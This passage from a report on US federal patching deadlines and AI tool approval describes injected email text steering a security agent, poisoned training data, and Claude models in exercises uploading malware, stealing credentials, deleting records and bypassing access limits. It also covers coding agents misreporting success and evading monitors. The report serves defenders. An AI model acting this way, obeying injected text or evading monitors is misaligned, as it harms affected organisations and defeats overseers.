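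The cloud rules are stricter than CISA's in one respect, because they require a company to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't. That is a sensible assumption now that AI agents can carry out so many of the steps, and CISA could adopt it for agencies. But it would shorten the deadlines for some flaws, such as from 14 days to three for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine.

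FedRAMP is more flexible about the remedy, letting a company take longer over the full repair if it first makes the flaw harder to reach or to exploit automatically. FedRAMP also has more power over companies than CISA has over agencies, because a company that loses its certification may lose its federal customers, whereas an agency can't be shut down for patching late.

### Whether agencies can patch in three days

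Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, said on LinkedIn that he expected frequent three-day deadlines. He was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up with them, adding that "we'll all find out together", CyberScoop reports. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

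Wiley Rein also objected that CISA had not addressed flaws that attackers exploit before the catalog lists them. The table partly addresses this by giving agencies three days to fix an unlisted flaw on an exposed machine if the attack can be automated and gives total control. The firm's other objection, about flaws with no patch, is harder to meet because an agency has nothing to install until the software's maker releases one. The agency can disconnect the machine or turn off the affected feature, and CISA asks agencies that have severe difficulty with a particular patch to contact it.

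Butera replied to such doubts on the day CISA issued the directive. CISA had discussed the deadlines with a few agencies beforehand and chose three days over 24 hours because it believed three days was achievable. "And the agencies will be able to meet it," he said, according to AFCEA. He pointed to the 180 days they had to prepare and offered CISA's help with triage. He mainly argued that the directive removes work as well as adding it. At one large agency that CISA analyzed, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade.

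That is a good argument for the directive's design, but one agency is a small sample, and 1 percent of a very large number can still require a lot of weekend work. The figure also covers only flaws known in the first half of 2026. AI could raise it by automating more attacks and by giving CISA more exploited flaws to list.

The general record on patching is poor. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, a decline that came before Mythos existed. Those figures are not specific to federal agencies, which have been under orders to fix listed flaws since 2021 and may do better.

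The faster a department finds flaws, the more its limited capacity to patch them matters. Suppose its staff can test and install fixes for 1,000 flaws a month and its scanners find 900, so the staff keep up. If a frontier model then raises the number found to 1,500, the staff can fix only 100 more a month than before, and the backlog grows by 500 a month, reaching 3,000 after half a year.

CISA's priorities would help this department a great deal. If its flaws divide up like those at the agency CISA studied, 15 of each month's 1,500 must be fixed within three days, 900 can wait for an upgrade, and 585 fall in between. The staff can easily handle the 600 that can't wait for an upgrade. The backlog still grows by 500 a month, but only with the flaws CISA considers least dangerous. If the share with three-day deadlines rose to 5 percent, the department would have 75 a month, or two or three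 a day, and having people available to test fixes on weekends would matter more than the total number of flaws.

Some of the 900 will become dangerous. When CISA adds a flaw to the catalog, the deadline to fix it becomes 14 days or less, and a department with thousands of postponed flaws could have several added on the same day. Major upgrades therefore need firm dates, because a flaw postponed until the next upgrade will stay open if nobody has scheduled or paid for that upgrade.

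Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said in June that "nothing's a magic wand" for fixing flaws or replacing old systems, and that AI would involve "a training curve" (reported by Kelley). The executive order assigned CISA and the agencies new work, subject to the money Congress had already provided. These limits suggest using Duffy's pilots to try AI on the slow parts of patching, such as finding every machine with the flaw, testing whether a patch breaks anything and preparing a way to undo it. If AI let the department in the example install 1,500 fixes a month instead of 1,000, its backlog would stop growing.

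## Approving AI tools and guarding against their failures

To use AI to test patches or investigate alerts, an agency's officials have to buy the tool, accept the risk of running it and keep checking it afterward. After its March meeting, OMB called for faster buying and approval. Suppose a department wants a cloud-based AI agent that investigates alerts and can suspend accounts. The department's logs would go to a company's machines.

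### Buying the tool

OMB director Russell Vought issued two AI memos on 3 April 2025, and OMB does not appear to have replaced either. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) governs how they buy it. The purchasing rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid or renew from 30 September 2025. Neither memo covers national security systems.

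The department must bring together officials with expertise in areas such as security, privacy and law. It must test the competing products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and consider setting up a test environment on its own network. The contract must let the department keep evaluating the tool afterward. The department must use test data it has chosen itself, and the company should not be able to see that data, since it could then tune the tool to the test.

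The contract must also bar the company from using the department's nonpublic data to train commercial models without consent. For a security tool, this protects the department's defenses as well as privacy, because a record of which alerts analysts ignore would be very useful to an intruder.

Vought exempts common commercial products with embedded AI. In applying the exemption, an agency considers whether the product is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. The rules still cover the alert agent because AI is its main purpose. An established monitoring product that has added an AI assistant might be exempt, even though the assistant can make the same mistakes. Many agencies get their defensive AI through such products, so the testing rules may not apply to much of it.

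A newer GSA contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, may fill part of that gap. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it lets the government run its own automated assessments of a language model and suspend the model's use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the clause covers AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which matters when a company's standard terms let it change a product without notice.

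### FedRAMP and the authorization to operate

A cloud service normally needs FedRAMP certification before a department can use it for federal data. FedRAMP reviews how the company protects its service, and agencies can reuse the results instead of each repeating the review. Certified companies must also keep meeting requirements such as CISA's patching deadlines. A program installed on the department's own servers may still depend on a cloud service if it sends each alert to a model hosted elsewhere.

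The department then needs its own ATO. Vought requires one before deployment for any AI system that an agency, or a company acting for it, operates as an information system. Staff define the system's boundary, rate the harm a breach would cause and choose security controls to match. An assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses, and a senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Because FedRAMP has already examined the company's machines, the assessor can focus on which logs leave the department, which account the agent uses, what that account can change and how staff would switch the agent off.

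Neither OMB memo gives a typical time or cost for an ATO. An average would be of little use because a tool that only reads logs needs much less testing than one that can suspend an administrator's account.

The assessor's checklist may also omit risks specific to AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards, designed its main catalog of controls for information systems in general. In August 2025 it began adapting those controls for AI, including AI agents. An assessor using only the general catalog might confirm that the agent's password is strong without testing whether a sentence in an email can change the agent's verdict.

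### Continuous ATO

An ordinary ATO describes a system at the time the official signed, and a significant change can require another review. AI companies may update their models every few weeks, so a department that fully reviewed each version would usually be running an old one. Under a continuous ATO, the official approves the way staff build, test and monitor the system. Updates can then go live without a new signature as long as the evidence stays within agreed limits.

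The Defense Department set three conditions for continuous ATOs in 2022: constant monitoring of security controls, the ability to respond to attacks as they happen, and a secure process for developing software. For the alert agent, the evidence might include a current inventory, automated scans for flaws, test results for each new version and a record of who changed its settings.

A continuous ATO mainly speeds up later updates. The first approval may take longer because the department has to set up the monitoring. A continuous ATO also relies on accurate data about machines and accounts, which many agencies lack. Scans check software and settings, so the agent could pass every scan even after the company installs a model that dismisses more real attacks. The department therefore has to test the agent's decisions as well.

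Vought had already told agencies to revisit their authorization policies, including continuous authorization for AI, by 29 December 2025. OMB called for continuous ATOs again less than three months later, probably because many agencies had made little progress.

### When a use counts as high-impact

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition includes effects on privacy, access to government services, critical infrastructure and information marked as sensitive. A use can be high-impact even if a person reviews every decision.

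Vought lists the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and routine network defense is not among them. Cyber defense tools are therefore not normally high-impact, but a tool can become so when an agency uses it differently. The table applies the memo's definition and list to some likely cases.

| Use of AI | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking alerts for analysts | Not high-impact | It affects the order in which staff read alerts |
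| Suspending an employee's account for 30 minutes | Usually not high-impact | The effect is brief and reversible |
| Deciding which members of the public can log in to a benefits site | Presumed high-impact | It controls access to benefits |
| Recommending discipline for an employee suspected of a leak | Presumed high-impact | It affects federal employment |
| Examining a suspect's computer for a criminal case | Presumed high-impact | It is forensic work for law enforcement |

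The second case is the least certain. If the account belongs to someone who runs a public service, suspending it could affect many other people.

For a high-impact use, the agency must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment, and have that assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the AI. It must also monitor the AI's performance, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, let people appeal decisions. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Vought accepts that some safety mechanisms have to act immediately, without a person's approval.

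Pilots can be exempt from these practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. The exemption would let a pilot begin sooner, but the pilot would still need an ATO because Vought keeps the two approvals separate. The exemption would be hard to justify once a tool had spread to several agencies.

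Agencies have some freedom to interpret the rules. The presumed list includes pre-employment screening, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not count. Such AI may inform a decision without being a principal basis for it. A SOC could make the same argument about an agent whose conclusions an analyst reviews. That would be reasonable if the analyst often disagreed with the agent, but less so if the analyst approved nearly everything.

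In October, the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, and experts have objected, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). The department has less freedom to waive OMB's rules. For high-impact AI, M-25-21 allows waivers only for a specific application and after a written risk assessment, and the agency must report each one to OMB within 30 days. The department's policy can affect other agencies because CISA, which is part of the department, supplies them with tools.

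### How a security tool can fail

A language model receives its instructions and the material it examines as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a SOC, attackers write some of that material, including phishing emails and the names of files they leave behind. An email might contain a sentence claiming that the security team has already cleared the message. If the agent treats this as an instruction, it will close the alert.

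Filters can catch some hostile instructions, but attackers can reword them, so it is safer to limit what a deceived agent can do. For example, the part of the system that reads the email could return only a verdict and a list of addresses, and a separate program that never sees the email could decide whether the rules allow suspending an account. The department can test this by hiding harmless instructions in staged emails. It should require a very low failure rate, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

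Corrupted training data can do similar damage more slowly. Suppose a model learns to rank alerts by training on how analysts closed earlier ones. An intruder with a stolen account could repeat an unusual but harmless action for months, such as copying a few public files at night. Analysts would close each alert as harmless, and the model would learn to rank that behavior low. The intruder could then copy secret files the same way.

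The private test data that Vought requires is a good safeguard against general damage to a model, because a corrupted model will do worse than the old one on known attacks. It is a weaker safeguard against damage aimed at one kind of behavior, which the test may not include. The department should also record where its training data came from and keep the previous version of the model, so it can revert if analysts find a problem.

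A tool's performance can also drift without an attack, because the department's network changes or the company changes the model. The earlier tool handled 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real. If a new email system raised its error rate on harmless alerts from 1 to 3 percent, false alarms would rise from about 100 a day to 300, and analysts would soon complain. But probably nobody would notice if its detection rate fell from 99 to 90 percent, even though it would then miss one real alert a day instead of one every ten days.

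Regular staged attacks can reveal that decline. In a set of 60, the tool would miss fewer than one on average at the old rate and six at the new one. Vought suggests quarterly or twice-yearly evaluations as examples, but a fault that appeared just after a quarterly test could affect about 900,000 alerts before the next one. According to Will, GSA's clause helps by requiring companies to report within seven days any change that materially degrades performance or weakens guardrails. The tool could sort 70,000 alerts in that time. A department that depends on the tool should ask for notice before the change and run its own tests before accepting the new version.

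Excessive access makes all these failures worse. If the alert agent uses a full administrator's account, one hostile email could lead it to suspend the whole security team. The department should give the agent its own account, with permission to read only the logs it needs and suspend only ordinary users. It could also limit the agent to a set number of suspensions, such as five an hour. This would not stop the first mistake, but it would give a person time to notice before the agent disabled the department.

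### Claude's unauthorized actions

Two disclosures by Anthropic provide some of the best evidence of what AI agents do when their access is too broad. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open.

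Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

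Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the fictional target had a similar name. It downloaded user data and deleted records. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real, though it continued in most reruns. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had studied less closely.

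Anthropic identified two problems, biased reading of evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, pursued their own goals or hidden their actions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models always wrote first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would take such an action on a real network.

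The October disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder behavior in a wider range of settings. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on the pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

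### What this means for a supervised SOC tool

The September incidents are a poor guide to how often a SOC tool would misbehave. The models were instructed to attack, without a definition of which systems were in scope. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time and lacked the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. An agent that looks up addresses for an analyst has a different task and much less time to go wrong. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely when Claude has not been told to carry out an attack.

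The October cases are closer to a SOC's work because some came from internal use. An agent investigating an alert may be unable to open an employee's mailbox, then find a copy in an unlocked backup. By reading that copy, it would complete the investigation but break the department's rules. An analyst who reads only the final report might be pleased with the result and miss the violation.

A department should therefore never rely on instructions to keep an agent within bounds. Anthropic's evaluators told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. Before deployment, the assessor should log in with the agent's account and try to reach the internet, the backups and the administrators' tools. This test matters most for models that look for software flaws, because they need to practice attacks. Anthropic had already seen Mythos Preview, the model CISA obtained in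 June, search for users' login details.

Monitoring can catch much of what access controls miss. Anthropic tested its monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one released model would have blocked all three, and the filters that check risky actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that can block an action as it happens also caught the behavior reliably. But monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Three incidents are a very small sample, and Anthropic was testing its own products. Even so, a SOC should have its monitors check the commands an agent runs as well as its explanations, because hostile text that misleads an agent might also mislead a monitor that reads those explanations.

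Ordinary use gives a better idea of how often agents mislead people. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion complete. If an alert agent misreported 2 percent of 3,000 investigations a month, analysts would receive 60 misleading reports a month. The rate in a SOC could be higher or lower, since investigating alerts is different from writing software.

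Safety tests may also make agents look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in tests and in similar real situations, where the agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six made the right choice less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test, accurately or not, changed the results substantially.

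This finding is reassuring about average behavior but less so about rare, serious failures, which a comparison of success rates can easily miss. Anthropic's checks before release did not lead it to expect misbehavior as severe as the September incidents. A department should make its staged attacks look like ordinary work, then compare the agent's behavior in them with its behavior in a sample of real investigations.

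### Faster approval and the cost of delay

While a tool is under review, analysts work through alerts by hand, and attackers, who don't need approval, use newer models. A long review can also be out of date by the time it ends if the vendor has replaced the model.

As a rough test, another month of review is worthwhile if the amount it would reduce the probability of a serious failure, multiplied by the loss from such a failure, is greater than the net benefit of a month's use. Suppose the alert agent would be worth $50,000 a month and a serious failure would cost $2 million. The extra month would have to cut the probability of failure by more than 2.5 percentage points, which is plausible if nobody has yet tested the agent against hostile emails.

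Suppose the department removes the agent's power to suspend accounts and lets it send data only to the company's certified service. If a serious failure would then cost $200,000, another month of review would have to cut its probability by more than 25 percentage points to justify the delay. Few reviews could do that, so the department should approve the limited version and continue testing the rest. Read-only access would not be enough by itself, because an agent that can read personnel records and reach the internet can still leak them.

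A wave of attacks strengthens the case for speed. If the tool would be worth $200,000 in a month like November 2026, the threshold for the full version rises from 2.5 points to 10. But staff dealing with a breach have little time to notice a new tool's mistakes. An agency would do better to finish approving a limited tool, and decide which extra powers it could turn on, before an emergency.

The SolarWinds attack is evidence both for and against continuous ATOs. It came through updates to trusted software, so a longer review before purchase would not have caught it, but continuous monitoring might have. However, a continuous ATO is fast because updates are accepted automatically, which would also help an attacker who had broken into an AI company. A department can reduce that risk by first running each update, except urgent security fixes, on a few machines for several days.

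Agencies can also save time by sharing evidence. Vought tells them to reuse assessments of AI performance and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. They must also share custom AI code with other agencies unless an exception applies, such as a security risk. If one of Duffy's pilots succeeded, the next department could start with the first department's test results, staged emails and list of permissions, but it would still have to test the tool on its own logs and check what the agent's account could reach on its own network.
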